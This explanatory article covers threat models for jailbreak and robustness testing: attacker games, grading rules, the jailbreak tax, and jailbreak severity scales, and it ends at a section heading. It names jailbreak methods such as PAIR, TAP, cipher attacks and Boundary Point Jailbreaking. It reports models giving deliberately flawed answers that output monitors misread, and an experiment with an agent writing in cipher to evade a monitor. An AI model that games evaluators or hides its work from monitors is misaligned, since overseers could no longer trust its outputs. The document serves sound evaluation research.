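# Attacker capabilities and threat models in alignment robustness testing

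## What a threat model is and how security practice writes one

Companies that build large language models train them to follow instructions but refuse some of them. A chat model should explain how nerves work and decline to help make a nerve agent. An assistant that reads someone's email should act for the owner of the mailbox, even if an email contains instructions to do otherwise. Alignment robustness testing checks whether this intended behaviour survives deliberate pressure, modification of the model or adverse conditions. Every such test assumes an attacker, if only implicitly, because someone has to apply the pressure. A threat model is a written statement of that assumption. It specifies what needs protecting and from whom, the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and what counts as a breach.

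Testers worry about two sources of harm, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses the model to cause. Misalignment is harm that comes from the model's own aims or dispositions, without anyone asking for it. Developers use safeguards against misuse, meaning any measures that stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, and monitoring accounts.

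The same type of defence can resist one attack and fail against another that is better suited to it. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files and then attacked it themselves. Against a nonlinear classifier, which can separate harmless from malicious files with a curved boundary rather than a straight line, their most aggressive evasion strategy worked for only 0.025% of malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation but suspected that the nonlinear transformation was hard to invert. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, reports that Biggio and his co-workers noticed the attack was suited to linear classifiers. They wrote another that followed the gradient of the classifier's own decision function, the direction in which a small change to the file moves the score fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used that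 attack and found that PDF detectors with nonlinear classifiers could be evaded. In Biggio and Roli's view, a classifier's resistance to an attack designed for something else gives no meaningful information about how it would withstand a worst-case attack.

### The attacker in cryptography

Cryptographers have dealt with this problem for much longer. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". The reason is that a user can replace a leaked key in minutes but has to build a new system if the design leaks. Security people criticize the opposite policy, relying on the enemy's ignorance of the design, as "security through obscurity".

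Kerckhoffs's principle specifies what the attacker knows, but not what the attacker can do. Dolev and Yao (1983) showed that a system's security also depends on the second. Public-key encryption usually works well against a passive eavesdropper, who taps the line and tries to decipher messages. But an active saboteur, who impersonates another user or alters messages, can defeat an improperly designed protocol that uses the same encryption. The attacker in the Dolev-Yao model controls the network and can overhear, intercept and compose any message. The only thing this attacker cannot do is break the cryptography.

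Internet engineers adopted a similar attacker as their working default. The standard guidance, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, remove, change or forge any packet, but that the computers at either end have not been compromised. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) repeats this passage but adds that a threat model of communications security alone may not entirely match today's reality. An attacker model can become outdated after years of use even if the protocols designed under it have no flaws.

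Cryptography's most exact way of writing down an attacker is as a player in a game with fixed rules. For the secrecy of an encryption scheme, the game runs like this:

1. A referee generates a key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker sends the referee messages of their own choosing and receives the encryptions.
3. The attacker hands over two messages of equal length. The referee picks one at random, encrypts it and returns the result, called the challenge.
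4. The attacker says which of the two it was.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so security is measured by the attacker's *advantage*, the amount by which their chance of winning exceeds one half. The scheme counts as secure if every attacker within a given limit on computation has a negligible advantage, usually one that shrinks exponentially as the key gets longer. This is the chosen-plaintext game. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker may also submit any ciphertext except the challenge and get its decryption back.

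That extra permission can determine whether a scheme is secure. ElGamal, a well-known public-key scheme, is secure in the chosen-plaintext game (under a standard assumption about the difficulty of a number-theoretic problem) but is easy to break once the attacker can request decryptions after seeing the challenge. Part of an ElGamal ciphertext is the message multiplied by a secret mask. The attacker doubles that part, asks for the decryption of the altered ciphertext, and halves the answer to recover the message. The rules allow this request because the altered ciphertext differs from the challenge. Attacks of this kind have also worked in practice. An adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack on early versions of the RSA padding in SSL, the protocol that used to secure web traffic, revealed session keys.

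Both games are instances of one form of claim:

$$\text{for every attacker } A \text{ with resources at most } R: \quad \Pr[A \text{ reaches } G] \le \varepsilon$$

In words, the claim is that no attacker with resources R reaches goal G with probability above ε (in the guessing game, the bound is one half plus the advantage). A single attacker who stays within R and does better refutes the claim. The game must also specify several things in advance, and the same things need specifying for systems about which nobody can prove anything. The right-hand column below gives them for an invented test of a chat model.

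| Part | Chosen-ciphertext game | A chat model (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The content of a message | The model's refusal to help make a nerve agent |
| Goal and win condition | Tell which of two messages the referee encrypted, more often than chance allows | Obtain instructions that an expert grader rates correct and usable |
| Knowledge | The whole scheme except the key | Public documentation only |
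| Access | Encryptions and decryptions on request | An ordinary account: text in, text out |
| Budget | A limit on computing time and on requests | 1,000 messages, one person, one week |
| Constraints | No decryption of the challenge | No stolen accounts, no copy of the weights |

Knowledge and access get separate rows because an attacker can have one without the other. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes what an attacker knows or observes from what an attacker can alter. Someone may know all of a model's parameters but be unable to change them on the company's servers. Conversely, a customer can fine-tune a model through a paid service without seeing its weights.

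### How machine learning took the scheme over

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker on a classifier by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to evade detection without disrupting normal operation (an integrity violation), to make the system unusable for its legitimate users (an availability violation), or to extract private information about the system, its data or its users (a privacy violation). The goal also includes whether the attacker targets particular inputs or any input, and whether they want one specific wrong label or any wrong label. Knowledge is written as a tuple θ = (D, X, f, w), for the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. For each of these, the attacker may have the original or a substitute they made themselves. Capability covers which data the attacker can manipulate, at training time (poisoning) or only at test time (evasion),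 and which changes the application permits. For instance, someone who disguises malware must keep it working as malware.

Once these are fixed, the attack is an optimisation problem. Let S be the attacker's starting samples and Φ(S) the collection of all altered versions of them that the constraints permit. A score then measures how well an altered version S′ serves the goal, given the attacker's knowledge θ. The best attack is the permitted version with the highest score:

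$$S_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{S' \in \Phi(S)} \text{score}(S', \theta)$$

The formula assumes an attacker who optimises. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), an earlier statement of the scheme, says explicitly that the adversary acts rationally towards a goal, within the limits of their knowledge and their ability to manipulate data.

Biggio and Roli also want results plotted as a curve of performance against attack strength. A test at a single low strength can miss a defence's failure at higher strengths, as one of their examples shows. The vision system of the iCub humanoid robot recognised 28 kinds of object, such as cups and detergents. A simple defence rejected any image whose internal representation lay too far from the training examples. It worked against small alterations, though it caused a few extra mistakes when there was no attack. It failed against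 larger alterations because the images' internal representations became indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker was aiming for, even though the images still looked nothing like that class to a human.

For images, researchers settled on one constraint above all. The attacker starts from a natural image x and may submit any x′ within a small distance ε of it; under the most common distance, this means changing no pixel by more than ε. A small enough change leaves the true content of the picture alone, so if the label flips, the classifier is wrong, and no human has to judge the matter. Robustness then has a formula, the average over images of the worst loss the attacker can cause:

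$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the penalty for error. Computing the maximum exactly is usually intractable, so testers approximate it with the strongest attack they can find, because a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that real attackers rarely confine themselves to tiny pixel changes, and calls this threat model "highly limited". The paper still defends using it, because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Robustness to small changes is therefore a necessary condition that researchers can measure, although it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks.

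The 2019 document by Carlini and colleagues is the field's best-known attempt to make its own testing more rigorous. They observed that most papers proposing defences soon turned out to be incorrect. They treat the threat model as part of the defence itself. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits can flip bits in the network's memory. An attack must also stay within the threat model to break the defence. If a defender claims security against changes of up to 1.5 under one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure may be useful research, but it does not refute that claim.

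Within the stated limits, the attacker must be *adaptive*, meaning that the tester designs or tunes the attack against the particular defence. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough. A typical problem is gradient masking, where a defence distorts the gradients that an attack relies on. The attack then fails, but the harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker who knows about the defence can find them another way. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, which is Kerckhoffs's principle again. They let a defender keep some things secret if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output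 from the observed one.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that a threat model should grant the attacker at least knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the model. The paper also warns against counting an attacker's effort as protection. If an attack takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another that is otherwise equally robust, the extra time adds no security. A threat model should limit the attacker's budget only where the limit would stop some attackers.

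Most of the 2019 paper is a checklist. It asks for a precise threat model, adaptive attacks with access to the whole defence, released code and models, and accuracy figures in the absence of an attack. Several items test the attack rather than the defence. Attack success must rise as the permitted change to the input grows, and if the classifier still does better than random guessing at very high distortion, something is wrong with the attack. Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't, and when they fail to, gradient masking is the likely reason. Testers should also combine attacks input by input. If one attack breaks half of the images and a second breaks the other half, each scores 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them breaks every image. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically. They expect that some completely ineffective defences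 would satisfy every item, and they point out that some of the strongest defences of the time failed some items.

One reason for adversarial testing is to find failures too rare for random testing to catch. A system that fails once in a billion random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random trials, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly, and if a strong attacker finds nothing, that is good evidence that the failure will not occur by chance either. The attacker here is a search method and need not resemble any real person, so adversarial testing is also relevant to misalignment, where no real person is attacking.

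### Why language models broke the form

Language models brought new security problems and new terms for them. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give a user help that its safeguards exist to block. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions that overrides the intended ones, and it is *indirect* when a third party hides it in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but normally the victim in an indirect injection.

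The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which the attack meets the stated win condition. An attacker who needs twenty tries for each of ten goals and reaches all ten has a rate of 5% by attempts but 100% by goals. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, states that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that readers cannot compare them directly across threat models or objectives.

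The difficulty starts with defining the threat model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even the small-perturbation problem for images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and they argue that language models have made adversarial problems harder. Three parts of the old form of threat model no longer hold.

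Researchers attacking language models dropped the constraint on inputs first. Limiting how far an attacker may change an image makes sense because the right label depends on the image. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the label "dog" is correct. Instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so there is no natural starting point from which to measure a change, and the attacker may enter any text. Researchers have used role-play, strings of gibberish and very long prompts. Some successful attacks are plainly meaningless, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just typed in, but there is no agreed rule for excluding them.

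The win condition is no longer exact either, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the output for telltale phrases, and later ones mostly use a second language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues call this circular. In their extreme case, a defence could run the same judge internally and block whatever it flags, which would make it score as perfectly safe by construction.

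A threat model also covers the attacker's power over the model itself. In the older work, even the strongest attacker could read the weights but not alter what the model does, because anyone allowed to retrain an image classifier could trivially make it perform badly. Such an attack is no longer trivial with a language model. The attacker wants a particular piece of help and doesn't mind if the model's other abilities suffer, so it makes sense to fine-tune the model or remove parts of it.

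The standard of adaptive attack is also harder to meet with language models, though less visibly. Against image classifiers, automatic attacks that follow the gradient outperform humans and reliably find the worst case. Gradients help much less with text because it comes in discrete pieces, and Rando and colleagues reported in early 2025 that people working by hand still beat automated methods at finding the worst inputs. That ranking may not last, but their underlying point does not depend on it. When the best known attack is whatever someone happened to think of, a failed attack gives little evidence about the attacks nobody thought of. Companies also update their closed models without notice, so a second team often cannot repeat the first team's test.

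Some people don't see this as a decline. One reply is that the field has moved from toy problems to real security, which was always messy. Another is that jailbreaks are conceptually an easier problem than image classification. A classifier must label a bowl of guacamole as guacamole and never give a cat that label, while a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it very hard to define the forbidden outputs and to check that a model never produces them. Others point out that newer models are harder to break. Rando and colleagues acknowledge progress against average attacks but see barely any against the worst case.

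Schwinn and colleagues (2025) start from a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They keep the older scheme and describe an attacker's capability by knowledge, constraints such as a perturbation budget, and computational effort. They favour the attacker with complete access to the model and its defences, because the strongest attacks measure a defence most accurately.

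The proposed remedies differ in how much they would standardise. Schwinn and colleagues want the field to adopt simple datasets, measurable stand-ins for harm, open models and public leaderboards so that groups can compare results. Rando and colleagues ask authors to state their purpose first. A paper about real-world security may demonstrate an attack on an ill-defined target if the potential harm is clear and immediate. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should pick a formal sub-problem, much as image researchers once did, though Rando and colleagues don't promise that this will succeed, given how work on the image problem has gone.

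Both remedies use simplified problems, and how much a result on one shows about the full problem depends on which row of the template the researcher simplifies. If the attacker may add only a fixed number of words before a harmful request and the win condition stays the same, every attack that works under this limit also works without it. A model that fails the simplified problem therefore fails the full one too, which is the same asymmetry that justified small pixel changes. If the researcher instead leaves the inputs alone and replaces the win condition with something easy to measure, such as whether the answer opens with "Sure, I can help you with that", neither a pass nor a failure shows whether the model would have helped. A model can begin that way and then write nothing useful, or it can omit that opening and give the harmful instructions.

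## What counts as a successful attack

An attacker's goal is something they want to bring about, such as getting into a company's network. The win condition is the rule a tester uses to decide whether an attack reached that goal. Testers cannot let an attack run on to a real break-in, so they choose a rule they can apply to the model's replies. Work on jailbreaks uses four such rules, and an "attack success rate" may rest on any of them:

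- *Policy-breaking reply*: the model produces something its developer wanted it to refuse.
- *Correct and usable answer*: someone could follow the reply and get the harmful result.
- *Universal jailbreak*: one reusable input works on most harmful requests in a domain.
- *Capability gain*: the attack lets someone do more than they could with the tools they already have.

A grader can check a single reply for a policy breach or a correct answer. Universality is a property of the input, so testing for it takes many requests. Capability gain depends on what the same person could have done without the model, which no transcript records.

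Suppose a user jailbreaks a model and asks it to break into a web server. The table grades four invented replies.

| Reply | Breaks policy? | Correct and usable? | Capability gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request again in different words, and nothing else | Depends on the grader | No | No |
| "Sure, here is the exploit", then code that does not run | Yes | No | No |
| Working code for a flaw that free scanners already find and exploit | Yes | Yes | No |
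| Working code for a flaw that no other tool can find | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Replies that break policy

The loosest rule counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a jailbreak if it contains none of 30 listed refusal phrases, has at least ten characters and doesn't begin with an error message from the provider. This rule is free and instant, which helps with about 215,000 replies to grade, but it would count a reply that merely changes the subject as a success. The paper reports a language model's verdicts alongside the rule's results.

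A classifier trained to detect harmful content catches some of these cases but makes other mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a reply may contain toxic language without answering the request, while a harmful answer may use neutral language. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) graded replies first with a guard classifier, the kind of model that developers use to filter conversations, and then with a judge that checked whether the reply completed the harmful task. The guard had inflated apparent success by 41–68% on attacks that hid the request in an encoding or in code. One of the defences in the study paraphrases the prompt, so its output restated the request, and the guard flagged the restatement as harmful.

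The choice of grader can have a much larger effect. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) graded the same 12 million replies from a small open model twice, the second time with a stricter classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The success rate fell from 4.4% to 0.3%. Each of the 400 prompts had 30,000 replies, however, and all but two prompts still produced at least one success under the stricter classifier. The change of grader therefore made almost no difference for an attacker who can retry freely and recognise a good answer.

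*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) confirms a jailbreak only if at least four of five models from different companies rate the reply as genuinely harmful. It uses a panel because single graders tend to reward a compliant opening. An earlier panel of three failed because one member confirmed 99–100% of the replies it saw, so a single vote decided the verdict.

A policy rule can still suit some purposes. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses the same rubric to grade replies to attacks in its jailbreak benchmark as it uses in its ordinary safety benchmark, because it wants to measure how much worse a model follows its rules under attack.

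### Replies that would work

Some replies appear to comply with a harmful request but leave out the dangerous content. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that some frontier models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. More capable models did this better. Every output monitor tested misclassified these replies as real jailbreaks, although simple classifiers reading the models' internal activations could reliably tell them apart. A tester who relies on the outputs would therefore count an attack as successful even though the malicious user got nothing of value.

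In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tried to build a grader that rejects these replies. They require a reply to be relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. Their system, SEAV, splits the reply into steps and checks each by web search. It then works out which steps must come before others and scores the whole procedure from 0 to 1 on how well someone could follow it. A score above 0.25 counts as a successful attack.

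Wu and colleagues tested SEAV on 154 replies from models that had deliberately given a flawed answer instead of refusing. SEAV labeled 42% of these replies jailbreaks, while five other graders labeled between 57% and 96% that way. The researchers did not check each reply for errors, so some of that 42% may be answers that the models meant to be flawed but were in fact correct. A second test used 137 ordinary how-to guides with their steps rearranged. When the new order was impossible to carry out, StrongREJECT, a well-known grader, changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had first passed, while SEAV changed its verdict on 61%. When the new order still worked, SEAV changed its verdict on 10%.

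Wu and colleagues then used SEAV to regrade multi-step replies that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 51% of the sample from one benchmark, 35% and 22% from two others, and none from the fourth. These figures measure disagreement between SEAV and the original labels, and nobody independently determined which was right. SEAV can also be lenient because it mostly checks what a reply contains, so it can pass vague instructions such as "drill a hole" that omit the specifics a person would need.

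A correctness rule can also understate the danger. Wu and colleagues accept that a model should refuse some requests outright, including those for sexual material involving children, threats against identifiable people, and routes to chemical or biological weapons. For these requests, they suggest counting any non-refusal as a failure, even if the answer is wrong. Their grader also scores one reply at a time, so it would miss a harmful request split into innocent-looking questions.

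### The dispute over the jailbreak tax

A wrong answer may not be deliberate, because the attack itself can make the model worse at the task, for instance by requiring it to decode a cipher first. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss the "jailbreak tax". The loss is hard to measure on harmful requests because it takes an expert to tell a good bomb design from a bad one, and outsiders usually have no unguarded version of the model for comparison.

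Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed some models not to discuss biology or mathematics, and fine-tuned others to refuse questions on those subjects. They also reworded school maths problems to trigger a model's existing safety training, so that "1 + 1" became "1 bomb + 1 bomb". Because the odd wording might confuse a model, they made a control version about unicorns and other fantasy items, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that version.

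They then ran eight jailbreaks and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy before anyone had taught it to refuse:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Refusals don't count towards the jailbroken accuracy, so the formula separates how often an attack gets an answer from how good the answers are.

Some attacks made the target model much less accurate. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies. Against Llama 3.1 70B with an instruction not to do maths, PAIR reduced accuracy on school maths problems by 91%, close to the study's largest loss of 92%. The model normally solves 94% of these problems, so it would have got about 8% of its answers right. On the bomb-themed problems, PAIR and a similar method called TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of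 the time, and accuracy fell by at most 26%.

Other attacks largely preserved accuracy, including fine-tuning the refusals away and many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. The models therefore still had the ability, and particular attacks were suppressing it. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and its tax. The tax did not rise with the difficulty of the maths problems or fall with model size, and it was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter Llama as for the 8-billion one.

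Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion about stronger models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested five of the company's Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly biology. Their 28 jailbreaks came largely from people who had attacked real safeguards for bounties or as professional testers, and 19 used ciphers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Averaged across jailbreaks and question sets, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with no limit on its thinking lost 7.7%.

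| Questions | Haiku 4.5: accuracy without → with jailbreak | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Hazard-related biology (WMDP) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

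This is partly because stronger models can read the ciphers. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy rose closely with decoding success, and that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Attacks that added more text to the prompt also reduced accuracy more.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used biology questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons. Without a jailbreak, the three Llama models scored between 69.5% and 82.8%, and the Claude models between 82.2% and 89.9%. The largest Llama was about level with Haiku 4.5, which still lost much of its accuracy when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues may have found that capability didn't reduce this loss because their strongest model was only about as capable as the weakest one Zhu and colleagues tested.

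The attacks also differed. Zhu and colleagues ran 28, but not PAIR or TAP, which were among those that lowered answer quality the most in 2025, so their results don't show how a strong model would do under either. Their questions were also harmless ones that the models would have answered without an attack. This measures how much the disguise lowers answer quality, but a model that deliberately gives flawed answers to harmful requests might still answer an exam question honestly, and the test would miss the deliberate flaws. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the results carry over to harmful requests.

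Results may differ on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent on open-ended biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. The experimenters wanted the agent to write only in cipher, because a monitor would notice plain text, but it reverted to plain text for much of its work. The drop might be larger if the attacker had to evade a real monitor, though a better attacker might reduce it.

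Zhu and colleagues recommend that a safety case, a developer's written argument that a model is safe enough to release, should not assume that jailbreaks make the model much less capable. The two papers support this advice, since both found attacks that barely reduced capability and a defender can't choose which attack is used.

### One key for a whole domain

Someone planning serious harm usually needs help with many steps, and a jailbreak that works on one question may fail on the next. A universal jailbreak removes that problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* defines it as one that consistently gets through safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries. Researchers use different thresholds for this. The testing group FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security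 Leaderboard* (2026).

Any such threshold also depends on what counts as a single success. If the grader counts any non-refusal, a prompt can qualify as universal even if every answer it produces is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested one strong candidate, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that an attacker can put in front of a question to stop a classifier from blocking the exchange. It got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers that protect three of the Claude models. On a separate set of harmless questions, it reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking by only 2%. An exchange counted as evading the classifier even if the reply was useless. The experiment did not grade any harmful answers for correctness, though it is reasonable to infer that the attack would yield correct ones.

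### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary by a security practitioner, describes how a disagreement about what counts as a successful attack led to the suspension of two AI models in June 2026. Amazon researchers had allegedly bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models worldwide.

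The government saw a leading model that could be jailbroken for offensive hacking as a national security risk. AI Frontiers describes the alleged jailbreak as narrow, but cites it as an example of why limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains still matter.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. It called the case borderline and said the work was routine for people who defend software. It also reported that several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstrations.

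The two sides could have agreed on what the transcript showed and still disagreed about whether the attack succeeded. Fable 5 had produced something its safeguards were meant to stop, and the code may well have worked, which makes the attack a success under the first two rules. Anthropic's argument was based on capability gain, that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new if weaker models could do the same.

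That argument is good, but it only covers the demonstrations in the report. An easy target doesn't show the difference between a strong model and a weak one. To show that the technique added nothing, someone would have to test it on problems that only Fable 5 could solve. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the answer.

Anthropic brought the model back at the end of June with a retrained classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and a US government testing centre confirmed the result. In the same announcement, the company proposed that the industry agree on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

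### Anthropic's draft scale

The model for the proposal was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 so that vendors, security teams and regulators can compare them. Others had already adapted the idea. A formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines four fractions, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.30\,R + 0.30\,F)$$

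V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects to which the technique transfers, and F the fidelity of the output. A jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. The formula does not account for what the attacker could do without the jailbreak.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published as an early draft in July 2026, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score comes from four axes, each of which includes an assumption about the attacker.

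*Capability gain* measures how much one successful jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with scanners, public exploit code and other widely available resources. The top score is for output that matches the work of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if only some of the model's many results work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the good ones.

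*Breadth* measures how many different things the attacker wants to do. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero, and one that works on many targets and types of attack scores high.

*Ease of weaponization* measures how easily an attacker who already knows a technique can turn it into a working attack. A high score means this takes little work and little experience with language models. Knowledge of hacking belongs under capability gain, so a jailbreak may be easy to run and still be useful only to experts.

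*Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential, can score zero. A leak therefore raises the rating even though the model and the technique haven't changed.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, unless capability gain is zero. In that case scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, because one output is dangerous enough on its own, because no fix is possible soon, or because the jailbreak combines with other open problems.

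Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious, assuming no other tool could. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output has a capability gain of zero and rates CJS-0.

### The industry version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but does not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

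The four axes are nearly the same under slightly different names: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum scores each from zero to three. It groups them into severity (how serious the jailbreak is) and likelihood (how easily someone could find and use it), then adds the two to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain is again decisive and sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating.

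The Forum gives a jailbreak three for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It gives zero for ease of discovery if finding the jailbreak takes a great deal of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. The baseline for judging what a jailbreak adds includes the black market. Getting a model to flood a website with traffic adds little because criminals already sell that service and people can use other models with fewer safeguards. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary policies and standard security ratings.

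The top of the capability-gain scale changed more. Anthropic reserves its highest score for expert-level help with severe consequences. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum gives a three when the jailbroken model can attack about as well as the same model with no safeguards, which amounts to a jailbreak tax near zero. The bottom of the Forum's scale compares the jailbreak with tools available elsewhere, while the top compares it with the model's own full ability. These standards can conflict, because a jailbreak might restore a mediocre model's full ability and still offer nothing that other tools don't, which would fit both a three and a zero. Zero seems to be the intended score, since the framework treats a jailbreak with no gain over other tools as meaningless.

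### Problems with the scales

Both scales let the baseline move, because a jailbreak that finds a flaw every scanner finds shouldn't be treated as an emergency. But the baseline also includes other companies' models. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model get lower severity scores, although no one has fixed anything. Each developer can then truthfully report that its own jailbreaks add little, because attackers can use other models instead. If the careless developer later repairs its safeguards, everyone else's scores should rise again, so someone has to keep rescoring old jailbreaks.

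Somebody also has to choose the baseline and judge the gain. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the baseline problem an open question, and under the new framework's moving baseline, someone must still decide which tools count as available, and to whom. Anthropic's rule that the score is only a floor should make it harder for a company to play down a finding. But the rule offers no protection if the gain is judged to be zero at the first step, as Anthropic argued it was for Fable 5, because the scoring then ends.

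Resilient Cyber raises the same conflict of interest, saying the scale will have a credibility problem if the companies whose models are scored also maintain it. The commentary argues for an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Its writer discloses being a founding member of OWASP's own project for scoring AI vulnerabilities.

CVSS gave people a common language, but organisations then used its scores to decide what to fix first, and the scores work badly for that. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision procedure, because a severity score does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system is exposed.

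Neither jailbreak scale has an axis for where the model is running. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Microsoft would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. A developer who scores a jailbreak of a general-purpose model can't know everywhere customers have installed it, so customers would have to do that part of the assessment themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did it for CVSS.

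## What the attacker knows and can see

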